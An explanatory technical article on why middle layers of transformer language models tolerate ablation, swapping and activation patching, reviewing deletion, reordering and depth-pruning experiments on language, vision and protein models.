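# The robustness of middle transformer layers to ablation and activation patching

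## What is a transformer layer, and how do researchers intervene on it?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It consists mostly of a stack of layers that share one design and differ only in their learned weights. Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with seven billion parameters, has 32 layers, and the 70-billion-parameter version has 80. To learn what a layer contributes, researchers often remove it or overwrite its output, then look at how the model's predictions change. The middle layers are called robust because removing one of them often changes the predictions little, whereas removing the first layer usually ruins them.

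### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has a learned vector, called an embedding, and the model starts with the embedding of the token at each position in the text. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each position, so the vector is always the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*.

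Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the current and earlier tokens, takes a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, also called a feedforward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Before each sublayer, a normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size. Early transformers normalised after the sublayer instead, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) note in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*.

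In the notation of Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, layer $l$ does the following to the stream $h_l$ that enters it:

$$a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)), \qquad \hat{h}_l = h_l + a_l$$

$$m_l = \mathrm{MLP}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(\hat{h}_l)), \qquad h_{l+1} = \hat{h}_l + m_l$$

The layer adds the attention output $a_l$ to the stream, then the MLP output $m_l$, and passes on the sum. After the last of the $L$ layers, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix $W_{out}$. The result, $\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_{out}$, contains the logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

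The Pythia models, used in many of the experiments, instead run the two sublayers in parallel, so the MLP takes $h_l$ as input rather than $\hat{h}_l$. The model still adds both sublayers' outputs to $h_l$.

Here, "layer" means the whole unit of attention and MLP with their normalisation, which other authors call a block. Some researchers use "attention layer" to mean only the attention sublayer, and removing that is a smaller intervention than removing a whole layer.

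### Why a deleted layer leaves a usable vector behind

Chaining the update equations from the first layer to the last gives

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} (a_l + m_l)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding. To delete layer $s$ is to set $h_{s+1} := h_s$, which takes two terms out of this sum. The terms from earlier layers keep exactly the values they had. The terms from later layers are still there too, though their values shift, because those layers now work on an altered input. The layer right after the gap gets a vector of the right length that still contains the embedding and everything the earlier layers added, and the normalisation step brings it to the usual size.

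A plain chain of layers has no such sum. Its output is $f_3(f_2(f_1(y_0)))$, and removing $f_2$ changes it to $f_3(f_1(y_0))$. The third function then has to work on the output of $f_1$, although in training it received only the output of $f_2$.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, compared the two designs in image classifiers. They trained a 15-layer VGG network, which is a plain chain, and a 110-layer residual network of 54 blocks on a standard set of small labelled images, then deleted one layer or block at a time without retraining. Deleting any layer of the VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. In the residual network, deleting most blocks had no noticeable effect, and deleting one of the few that also reduce the image resolution did modest damage. They explain the difference by counting the paths from input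 to output. The VGG network has only one, so deleting any layer breaks it. In a residual network, a signal can pass through or around each of the $n$ blocks, which makes $2^n$ paths, and deleting one block leaves half of them intact.

The equations guarantee that removing a layer leaves a vector of the right shape that contains the earlier contributions, but only an experiment can show whether the remaining layers can turn that vector into a good prediction. For example, the residual stream bypasses the first layer of a language model just as it bypasses later layers, yet the model usually fails without the first layer.

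### Ablation, deletion and swapping

Ablation means replacing a component's output with something that carries no information about the current input. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, mean ablation with the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input.

Zero ablation is the easiest method to carry out but the hardest to defend, because zero is not a neutral value for most components, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If an MLP adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers may depend on that constant. Zero ablation removes the constant along with whatever was specific to the input, so the damage overstates how much the model needed the specific part. Mean ablation keeps the constant, but an average of many activations may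 resemble none of them. Resample ablation always inserts a vector that the model actually produces. *Causal scrubbing*, a write-up of a method for testing explanations of a network's behaviour, favours it for ablating a component, as do McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) in *The Hydra Effect*. Resampling is noisy, since a single random replacement can have an unusual effect, so McGrath's team drew replacements from 15 alternative prompts and averaged the effects. Mean ablation instead averages the activations first and runs the model once on the result.

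Deleting a layer means zero-ablating both of its sublayers at once. When $a_s$ and $m_s$ are both zero, the update equations reduce to $h_{s+1} = h_s$. Researchers also talk about dropping or skipping a layer, which for a single layer is the same operation.

Swapping keeps every layer and changes the order. Write $F_l(h)$ for everything that layer $l$ adds when its input is $h$. Two neighbouring layers normally turn $h$ into

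$$h + F_1(h) + F_2\big(h + F_1(h)\big)$$

and after a swap the result is

$$h + F_2(h) + F_1\big(h + F_2(h)\big)$$

After the swap, the second layer no longer receives the first layer's contribution, and the first layer receives the second's, which it never did in training. If neither layer's output depended much on the other's, the two expressions would be nearly equal. Swapping therefore tests how much the model depends on the order of the layers, while deleting a layer tests how much it depends on that layer being present.

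### Activation patching

Activation patching also overwrites an activation (any vector that the model computes along the way), but the replacement comes from a run that the experimenter has chosen with care. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, illustrate it with the prompts "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The procedure takes three runs:

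1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt and store the activations. The model's answer is "Paris".
2. Run the Colosseum prompt. The answer is "Rome".
3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one activation with its stored counterpart from the first run, and let the model compute everything after that point as usual.

For example, researchers might overwrite the MLP output of layer 10 at the last token of the landmark's name. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", that vector carried information about which landmark the prompt mentions. Researchers repeat the third run for every layer and position of interest and plot the results.

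Researchers can also copy activations from the Colosseum run into the Eiffel Tower run, to see whether the model becomes less likely to answer "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising, and the opposite direction denoising. They list noising and resample ablation as the same technique. Patching in an MLP output from an unrelated sentence, for example, is the same as resample-ablating that MLP. The source input can resemble the original more or less closely. Compared with the Colosseum prompt, "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark but not the language or the type of question, "Il Colosseo è dentro" changes the language but not the landmark, and an unrelated sentence changes all three.

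The effect of a patch also depends on whether researchers copy a sublayer's output, which is one term in the sum above, or the stream at a given depth, which is the whole sum up to that point. Copying the stream at every position makes the rest of the run identical to the source run, whatever the later layers do. A large effect from patching the stream at layer 20 is therefore not evidence that layer 20 itself contributed much.

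Patching can also leave the output unchanged when the patched component matters. If an answer needs two components together, restoring only one of them in the Colosseum run may have no effect, even though the model cannot produce the answer without it. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these techniques for non-experts, overlooks this case when it says that an unchanged output means the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

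### Direct and total effect

Altering a component can change the model's output in two ways, because the component's output vector is both a term in the final sum and part of the input to every later layer. The total effect is the change in the model's output when all later components respond to the alteration. The direct effect is the change when every later component keeps its output from the normal run, so that only the altered component's term in the sum differs.

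The direct effect has a simple formula, because the logits are a linear function of the summed outputs once the final normalisation factor is fixed. Replacing $a_s$ with $\tilde{a}_s$ at the position of the prediction changes the logits directly by

$$\frac{(\tilde{a}_s - a_s)\,G\,W_{out}}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma$ is the size by which the final normalisation divides the stream and $G$ holds its learned scaling factors. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on this prediction at all, since its output can reach the last position only through attention in some later layer.

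An ablation's direct and total effects can differ widely. Suppose an attention sublayer contributes 2 to the logit for "Paris", so zeroing it has a direct effect of −2. If later layers add 1.5 more to "Paris" than before because the stream has changed, the total effect is only −0.5. If their contributions to "Paris" depended on the missing vector, those could fall by 4, for a total effect of −6. Deletion experiments and ordinary activation patching both measure the total effect, so a small measured effect is compatible with a large direct one.

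The logit lens, which the pseudonymous author nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, computes $\mathrm{Norm}(h_l)\,W_{out}$ by applying the final normalisation and output matrix to the stream $h_l$ at an intermediate depth. This gives the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that depth, without changing the run.

### Measuring the change

Some measures compare the altered model with the original one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this for the whole distribution over next tokens. With $P(t)$ for the original probability of token $t$ and $Q(t)$ for the probability after the intervention, it is

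$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

which is zero only if the two distributions are identical. Agreement of the top prediction is coarser: it is the share of positions at which both models rank the same token first. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, report it under the name "relative accuracy", but it has nothing to do with being right. An altered model can agree perfectly with the original about a wrong answer.

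Patching studies often use the logit difference, here the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". Zhang and Nanda rescale it so that the unpatched Colosseum run scores 0 and the Eiffel Tower run scores 1. The metric measures the model's preference between the two answers and ignores anything that raises or lowers both logits equally. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it can mislead. The Colosseum run starts out strongly favouring "Rome", so a patch that merely damages the model, pushing all logits towards equality, also raises the score. If the two unpatched runs favour their own answers equally strongly, a patch that makes all logits equal scores 0.5.

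Perplexity and benchmark accuracy instead compare the model's output with the right answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the token that comes next. A value of 10 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Benchmark accuracy is the share of correct answers on a fixed test, such as a set of maths word problems. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) rescale their language-model benchmark scores so that 0 corresponds to guessing and 1 to the intact model's performance.

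These measures can give different results for the same intervention. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit can raise its probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on its initial probability, and the top prediction may not change in either case. Removing a layer can barely affect accuracy while shifting the KL divergence at nearly every token.

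### Which layers are in the middle?

From here on, "middle layers" means all layers except the first few and the last one or two. Researchers have no agreed boundary. Lad's group contrasts the middle with the first and last layers. Sun and colleagues grouped layers by measuring how similar the stream's direction is after different layers. In Llama 2 7B, they found two "beginning" layers, two "ending" layers and a large block of mutually similar layers between them. In the 13B version, which has 40 layers, they found three beginning layers and one or two ending layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts divide the model in half and write about the second half. In a 32-layer model, that half excludes fourteen layers that Sun's grouping puts in the middle and includes the two ending layers.

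## What happens when one layer is deleted or swapped with its neighbour?

The main evidence for robust middle layers comes from *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2025), first posted in June 2024 and published in its final version at the NeurIPS conference. Lad and colleagues deleted each layer in turn, and swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, in eight language models. Four were GPT-2 models from OpenAI, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters and 12 to 48 layers. The other four were Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 24 or 32 layers. The study also covers three Phi, three Qwen 2.5 and two Llama 3.2 models, but its main deletion and swap results are for GPT-2 and Pythia.

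Lad's group ran each altered model, without retraining it, on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. They measured the KL divergence between its predictions and the intact model's, how often the two models' top predictions agreed, and the change in entropy. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probabilities across tokens. It is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely.

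Pythia was trained on the Pile, which also includes text similar to GPT-2's training data. The results therefore describe how the models perform on familiar text after a layer is deleted or swapped, averaged over all kinds of token. The study lists this averaging as a limitation because it could hide large effects on particular kinds of token.

### How much survives

According to the study's abstract, the models retain 72–95% of their original top-1 accuracy after a deletion or swap. The body of the preprint instead reports how often the top prediction matches the intact model's, so the range most likely means that 72–95% of top predictions stay the same. Neither the preprint's abstract nor the published one specifies which layers the range covers. It cannot describe the first layer alone, because deleting or swapping that layer ruins the predictions, so it presumably describes later layers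 or an average over layers.

The middle layers are robust in the sense that the model still works without any one of them, but at the lower end of the range, removing or moving a single layer changes more than a quarter of the top predictions. According to the abstract, models with more layers were more robust, which is plausible because each layer is a smaller share of the whole.

In the middle layers of all the models, swapping two neighbouring layers did less harm than deleting one. For example, swapping layers 3 and 4 gives the order 1-2-4-3-5, while deleting layer 3 gives 1-2-4-5. The only difference is that the swapped model still runs layer 3, one place late, so the smaller harm from swapping means that layer 3 still helps there. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some operations in a forward pass commute, meaning that they give about the same result in either order, but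 they say this needs more experiments.

An appendix to the preprint compares what each sublayer of GPT-2 XL and Pythia 1.4B adds to the stream in the normal model and after a swap. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most sublayers' outputs pointed in a similar direction in either position, but for attention sublayers in the second half of Pythia, the similarity fell with depth.

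In the first half of the network, an MLP that ran one place early produced an output closer to that of the MLP it displaced than to its own usual output. In the second half, each MLP's output kept its usual direction, nearly perpendicular to the outputs of its neighbours. Swaps may therefore do little harm in the first half because neighbouring MLPs do overlapping work, and in the second half because each MLP adds much the same thing wherever it runs.

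### Why the first layer is the exception

Deleting the first layer, or swapping it with the second, produced predictions with very high entropy, meaning the models spread their probability over a great many tokens rather than getting stuck repeating one. Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer is more an extension of the embedding than a normal layer. On this view, the embedding table provides only a raw form of the token, and the first layer converts it into the form that all the later layers work with.

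They consider this especially true of Pythia, which runs attention and the MLP in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP receives only $h_0$, the embedding of a single token. One could compute that MLP's output in advance for every token in the vocabulary and store the results as a second embedding table.

However, the argument applies only to Pythia's first MLP. The attention sublayer in the same layer reads earlier tokens, so the first layer as a whole still depends on context. GPT-2 runs the sublayers one after the other, so its first MLP receives $h_0 + a_0$. The attention output $a_0$ contains information from earlier positions, so this MLP also depends on context.

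The preprint also says that without the first layer the rest of the network has no access to the immediate context. That seems too strong, since every later layer has its own attention sublayer and can still read the neighbouring tokens. The more plausible part of the explanation is that the later layers receive input unlike any they received in training. The swap result supports this, because the model fails even though no component is missing. After the swap, the second layer receives bare embeddings, and the first receives embeddings that the second has already altered.

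Lad's group deleted layers by zero ablation, which can exaggerate the damage because it also removes a layer's constant output. The missing constant cannot fully explain the damage, because predictions also collapse when the first layer is swapped with its neighbour and so stays in the model. The idea that the first layer acts as an extended embedding is still an inference from how sensitive that layer is. A sharper test would replace the first layer's output with its average for each token and measure how much of the model's performance returns.

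### The last layer, and why GPT-2 holds up better

The last layer is a less consistent exception. In the Pythia models, swapping the last two layers was about as catastrophic as intervening on the first layer, and again led to very high-entropy predictions. The GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions after the same swap. Later in the preprint, Lad and colleagues write that removing or moving the final layer breaks the model, which does not fit their GPT-2 swap results.

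They speculate that order matters at both ends of the network because the layers there change the stream the most. But the MLP output is largest in the final layers of every model they measured, so this does not explain why GPT-2 tolerates the swap. They also noticed something else unusual about GPT-2's last layer. In all the models, the attention output shrinks relative to the MLP output through the later layers, but in GPT-2 it jumps up again at the very end. They guess that this happens because GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits, but they do not test the guess or connect it to the swap.

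GPT-2 was the more robust family overall, and Lad's group suggests two reasons. One is dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step and probably leads a network to store the same information in several places. The other is that GPT-2's layers are smaller. Dividing total parameters by the number of layers gives about 31 million per layer for GPT-2 XL and about 58 million for Pythia 1.4B, so deleting a layer from GPT-2 XL removes roughly half as many parameters.

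The experiment cannot separate these reasons from each other or from the other differences between the families, such as the parallel sublayers and the number of layers, as Lad and colleagues acknowledge. An older result on image networks suggests that dropout may not matter very much. Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with stochastic depth, which skips whole blocks at random during training and so prepares the network for this kind of deletion. This made the network only slightly more resilient than ordinary training did. But their ordinary network was already so robust that there was little left to improve, so the comparison with language models is loose.

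### Earlier deletion experiments

Researchers were deleting layers from trained networks well before 2024. Veit and colleagues did it to image classifiers in 2016. They expected any network to break, and were surprised by how resilient their 110-layer residual network was. A 200-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied set of images, gave similar results. The exceptions in both networks were the blocks that reduce the image resolution. These blocks change the shape of the data, which no layer in the middle of a standard language model does.

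Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on a language model, Pythia 6.9B, in an appendix to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They deleted each of its 32 layers in turn and measured the loss on held-out text from the Pile. Only the first layer was crucial. Removing any other layer caused what they describe as a "nearly imperceptible" increase in perplexity.

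This agrees with Lad's results for the first and middle layers, but less well for the last. Lad's group tested Pythia 6.9B and count its family among those that depend on the final layer. The explicit result for Pythia's last layer concerns a swap, which could well do more damage there than a deletion. A deletion gives the output matrix the stream that the last layer would have received, whereas a swap adds the second-to-last layer's output just before the output matrix, where no later layer can correct it. But Lad and colleagues also say that removing the final layer breaks the model, which is hard to reconcile with a barely visible increase in perplexity.

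The special role of the first layer is a finding about language models. Belrose's group suggest that it is a general phenomenon, and say that Veit and colleagues found the first layer exceptionally important in residual image networks too. The 2016 paper by Veit and colleagues does not support the comparison, since it singles out only the blocks that reduce resolution.

### Does the shape hold in newer language models?

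The models in these experiments are small and old by the standards of 2026. *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (2026) covers more recent models and ranks their layers by how much ablating each one affects the model. The table lists the top-ranked layers in five models, with layers numbered from 0.

| Model | Number of layers | Most important layers under ablation |
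|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 0, 7, 11–13, 24 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 0, 6, 8, 17, 29, 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 0, 1, 6, 45–48, 63 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0, 1, 2, 7, 14, 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 0, 13–19, 35, 73 |

The first layer is on every list. The last layer is on only two, for Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, so its importance again varies between models. Most of the other listed layers are well inside the network, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, seven of the ten are consecutive layers from 13 to 19. The lists rank layers without giving the size of the effects, so a layer could rank highly even if removing it did very little. The middle layers could therefore still be robust. However, the lists rule out a pattern in which damage is greatest at the two ends and falls steadily towards the centre.

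The same study found a pattern closer to that curve in Mamba, a family of language models whose layers carry a running summary of the text from one token to the next instead of using attention. In the 370-million-parameter version, the five most important of the 48 layers were 0, 39, 45, 46 and 47.

A much clearer counterexample comes from SmolLM2-135M, a 30-layer language model with only 135 million parameters. *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports how its perplexity changed when each layer was removed. Again counting from 0, removing layer 14 raised perplexity by 5%, and removing layer 17 lowered it slightly. But removing layer 8 multiplied perplexity by about 25, layer 10 by about 100, and layer 11 by about 635. Removing layer 1 raised it 28-fold, so the most damaging deletion in the middle was far worse than one near the start.

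Even in this model, 21 of the 30 layers fell into the study's two lowest categories, "redundant" and "minor". Most middle layers are dispensable one at a time, but a few are essential. Size alone probably does not explain the difference, since GPT-2 Small has about as many parameters and Lad et al. describe nothing similar there.

The perplexities show that later layers cannot work without something that layer 11 adds. That could be the result of some elaborate computation or a fixed offset that the later layers depend on. The perplexities therefore do not justify the study's description of layer 11 as the "model brain" and layers 8 to 11 as the core of the model's reasoning.

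Two other studies measured how much skipping a layer changes the computation in later layers. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models while the models processed maths word problems. Skipping a layer in the second half changed later computation much less than skipping one in the first half. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) skipped single layers in Qwen3 base models, either throughout the generation of an answer or only while the model read the prompt. Skipping a layer in a band inside the network affected later computation more than skipping an outer layer.

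The two studies measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Lad's. A middle layer can change what many later layers compute without changing the most likely next token. Lad's measures also start from ordinary text, where many tokens are easy to predict, whereas the Qwen3 experiment follows the effect of a missing layer through a whole generated answer.

Hybrid models, which combine attention with components like Mamba's, can show a different pattern, in which the damage declines from front to back. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) tested Falcon-H1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 0.25 and the intact model scored 0.568. Removing all the Mamba-like components from the first third of the layers reduced the score to 0.255, compared with 0.454 for the middle third and 0.538 for the last third. However,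 removing components from a third of the layers at once is a much larger intervention than deleting one layer, and it cannot show whether any single layer matters much more than the others.

### Transformers for 3D vision and proteins

Outside language models, the redundant layers can be in quite different places. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (Zhang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) studied VGGT, π³ and VGGT-Ω, three transformers that reconstruct a 3D scene and the camera positions from a set of ordinary images. In each model, an image encoder processes every image separately, then a stack of 36 or 48 layers combines the views. Zhang's group removed every possible run of consecutive layers from this stack, from a single layer to all of them, which produced 3,018 altered models in total. They scored these models on indoor and outdoor scenes by the errors in the camera positions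 and the reconstructed surfaces.

Removing a layer did the least damage in a broad region near the start of the stack and a narrower one near the end, and the most damage between them. The pattern was similar in all three models, on all four datasets, and for both kinds of error. It is nearly the reverse of the pattern in language models, where the early layers are fragile and the middle layers are robust.

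Part of the reversal may arise because the layers are counted from after the image encoder, which Zhang and colleagues left intact. In these models the encoder is itself a large pretrained network, and it has already converted the raw input into a usable form before the data reach the first layer of the stack. If the first layer of a language model is fragile because it performs that conversion, that reason does not apply to the first layer of this stack. The encoder's role does not explain why the middle layers are so sensitive. Zhang and colleagues say the origin of the pattern is unclear, and list the architecture, the training objective, the pretrained visual features and the course of training as possible causes.

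Protein language models are closer to ordinary language models. They are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) skipped layers in 26 models from seven families. Two families predict the next amino acid from the preceding ones, as GPT-2 does with words. The other five predict hidden amino acids from the context on both sides.

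For the models that fill in hidden amino acids, Siji's group hid 15% of each sequence and skipped a layer at a random subset of positions. They then measured how much the later layers changed at hidden positions where they had not skipped the layer. In most model families, skipping an early or middle layer had a large effect and skipping a late one had little. This difference generally grew with model size. In the largest ESM2 model, which has 15 billion parameters, a large share of the layers in the second half barely affected the layers after them.

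All five families that fill in hidden amino acids also had a region of weak effects among the early layers. Those layers may still be necessary, because the measure records only what reaches other positions, and a layer that does essential work on each amino acid separately would score low. Siji and colleagues similarly suggest that the early layers may refine features at each position that become important to other positions only later. The fragile first layer of GPT-2 might also look fairly harmless on such a measure.

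Unlike the other protein models, ESM3 has its weakest effects concentrated in the earliest layers. It accepts a protein's three-dimensional structure as input as well as its sequence. Siji's group gave it the same proteins in each form separately and compared the internal vectors. The vectors for sequence and structure were very similar through roughly the first 60% of the layers, then diverged. When the group used each layer's output to predict the effects of mutations, the predictions hardly improved over those same layers, and most of the gain came later. They propose that ESM3 uses its early layers mainly to bring the two kinds of input into a common form. DPLM2, the other model in their study that accepts both, has no such early phase, and its weakest effects are in the late layers. Siji and colleagues suggest that one possible reason for the difference is that DPLM2 started from a model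 already trained on sequences alone.

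## How many middle layers can be removed, reordered or repeated?

Deleting one middle layer, or swapping it with a neighbour, usually leaves most of a language model's predictions intact. To find out how far this tolerance extends, Sun and colleagues altered whole blocks of middle layers in Llama 2 7B and BERT-Large, an older 24-layer model from Google that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting it word by word. They centred each block on the middle of the stack and gradually widened it until it covered nearly every layer. The layers outside the block ran as normal.

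The Llama 2 results are a cleaner measure of robustness than the BERT results because Llama 2 was never retrained. BERT's standard tests include fine-tuning on each task, which gives the model a chance to adapt to its new layer arrangement.

### Six ways to rearrange the middle

The table illustrates the six changes in a seven-layer model whose middle block is layers 3 to 5. It lists them roughly from least to most harmful, based on the median benchmark score for Llama 2 7B and the average score for BERT.

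| Change | Order in which the layers run |
|---|---|
| None | 1-2-3-4-5-6-7 |
| Looped parallel | 1-2-(3, 4 and 5 side by side, three times)-6-7 |
| Random order | 1-2-4-3-5-6-7, for example |
| Reversed order | 1-2-5-4-3-6-7 |
| Parallel | 1-2-(3, 4 and 5 side by side)-6-7 |
| Skipped | 1-2-6-7 |
| Copies of the centre layer | 1-2-4-4-4-6-7 |

When Sun et al. skipped consecutive middle layers, scores on most benchmarks fell gradually as the number of skipped layers grew. Skipping the same fraction of layers lowered scores about as much in Llama 2 13B and 70B as in Llama 2 7B.

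Reversing the block did less harm than skipping it. Each layer still contributed something useful, even though its input came from the layer that normally follows it. Random order, averaged over ten shuffles, did even less harm. Sun and colleagues point out that reversal is the extreme case. It puts every pair of layers in the block in the wrong order, while a random shuffle leaves half the pairs in the right order on average.

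In the parallel version, every layer in the block receives the same stream $h$, and the next layer receives the average of their outputs. Each output is $h$ plus that layer's own contribution $F_l(h)$, so for a block of $M$ layers the average is

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} F_l(h)$$

Running the middle layers in parallel and averaging their outputs worked better than skipping them but worse than reversing their order, which Sun and colleagues found curious. One possible reason is that averaging divides each layer's contribution by $M$, the number of layers averaged, in addition to the layers not receiving each other's outputs.

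The looped version feeds the average back into the same layers and runs them all again, three times in the main test. It scored best of the six versions. Sun's group tried it because some layers might contribute only after others have. They compare the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, where the painter of wheels may add nothing until someone has painted a car.

Another possible explanation is that repeated rounds make up for the shrinking caused by averaging. If the contributions of the $M$ layers changed little from round to round, three rounds would add $3/M$ of their sum, and adding all of it would take $M$ rounds. The best number of rounds did rise roughly in proportion to the number of layers in the block, except when the block covered almost the whole model. When the block was a single layer, so that averaging shrank nothing, three rounds did no better than one. The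 study did not test running the layers in parallel and adding their contributions at full strength, which would help distinguish the two explanations.

Replacing every layer in the block with a copy of the centre layer (layer 16 in Llama 2 7B and layer 12 in BERT) was by far the worst change. Scores soon dropped to the level of guessing, although the model still ran its usual number of layers.

### A shared representation, but different functions

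Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a representation, meaning that each can use the others' output. Their evidence is that a layer can still work with a residual stream that has skipped several layers or passed through them in reverse order. They also conclude that the middle layers perform different operations on this representation, because copies of one layer cannot replace the rest.

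The copies could have failed for two reasons, though. The model loses what the other layers in the block would have added, as it does when they are skipped, and it also adds layer 16's contribution many times over. Since the copies did worse than skipping, the repeated addition must also do harm. Sun's group saw signs of this when they compared the stream after different layers. With five middle layers skipped, the pattern of similarities looked like that of the intact model. With copies, the stream drifted further away at each repeat, and its variance rose sharply in the last two layers.

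The results with copied layers still show that the middle layers aren't interchangeable, because the intact model runs the same number of layers there without drifting. But they are weak evidence about how much the layers' functions differ. A fairer test would scale down each copy's contribution to keep the total near its usual size.

### Which benchmarks and models suffered most

Sun and colleagues tested Llama 2 on five benchmarks. ARC contains school science questions, and GSM8K contains maths word problems. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In WinoGrande, it identifies which person or thing an ambiguous pronoun refers to. LAMBADA measures how well it predicts words in a passage.

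Scores on GSM8K and ARC fell fastest under most of the changes, including skipping the layers, reversing them and running them in parallel. When the layers ran in parallel, performance declined gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one example, the altered model was asked for the cost of three sets of clothes. It set up the right multiplications but got the answers wrong, giving 142 for three times 42.

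Sun's group take this to mean that reasoning depends more on layer order than "semantic" tasks such as HellaSwag do. That is plausible for arithmetic, since multiplying two numbers within one forward pass probably takes several steps, each needing the previous result. But GSM8K also differs from HellaSwag in format. On GSM8K the model has to write out a whole solution, which one wrong number can spoil, whereas on HellaSwag it only has to rank four endings. This difference cannot explain the fall on ARC, which is multiple choice like HellaSwag.

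Mistral 7B, which has a similar design to Llama 2 7B, gave much the same results. Pythia 6.9B was less robust, especially to changes in layer order. Pythia was also less robust than GPT-2 when Lad and colleagues deleted and swapped single layers, so Pythia models may depend unusually strongly on layer order.

### Removing a quarter or half of the layers for good

Depth pruning uses this tolerance to reduce a model's memory use and make it run faster by removing layers. Two papers from March 2024 made the approach well known. Their methods remove the layers that change the direction of the residual stream least, on the theory that removing these will harm performance least.

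Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, give each layer a score that they call Block Influence. With $h_l$ for the stream that enters layer $l$, the score is

$$BI_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}\right]$$

where the average runs over the tokens in a sample of books. The fraction is the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, so a layer that leaves the direction of the stream unchanged scores 0. They rank the layers by this score and delete the lowest.

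Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, choose a whole block at once. To remove $n$ consecutive layers, they look for the starting layer $l$ that minimises the angular distance

$$d(h_l, h_{l+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right)$$

at the last token of each sample text. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 0.5 for perpendicular ones.

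Men et al. removed about a quarter of the layers from four models without retraining. Taking nine of the 32 layers out of Llama 2 7B lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, only from 45.4% to 44.0%. For the 13B version, which lost ten of its 40 layers, their results table shows a fall from 55.0% to 54.7%, although their introduction gives the pruned model's score as 52.2%. On average across 13 benchmarks, the pruned 7B and 13B models kept 86% and 92% of their original scores, respectively. Those percentages somewhat overstate how much ability the models kept, because guessing alone would earn a good share of the original score on multiple-choice tests.

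Scores on writing tasks fell much more. On XSum, which asks for a one-sentence summary of an article, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 19.4 to 0.7, and the 13B version's fell from 23.5 to 17.6. Men and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate as a model writes, and that larger models withstand this better.

They also pruned a version of Llama 2 7B that stores its weights at lower precision. After they removed nine layers, it answered MMLU exam questions as well as before, still scoring 43%, but it was much worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 8.0 to 40.8.

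Gromov and colleagues went further, pruning seven models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters and then retraining them briefly. As they removed more layers, accuracy on MMLU stayed nearly flat and then dropped sharply to the level of guessing. The drop came at very different points:

| Model family | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapsed |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | about 35% |
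| Phi-2 | about 25% |
| Qwen | about 20% |

Llama 2 70B could lose roughly 40 of its 80 layers before its score collapsed. Gromov's group suggest that deeper models can lose more layers, or that the smaller models had less redundancy because they had received more training for their size.

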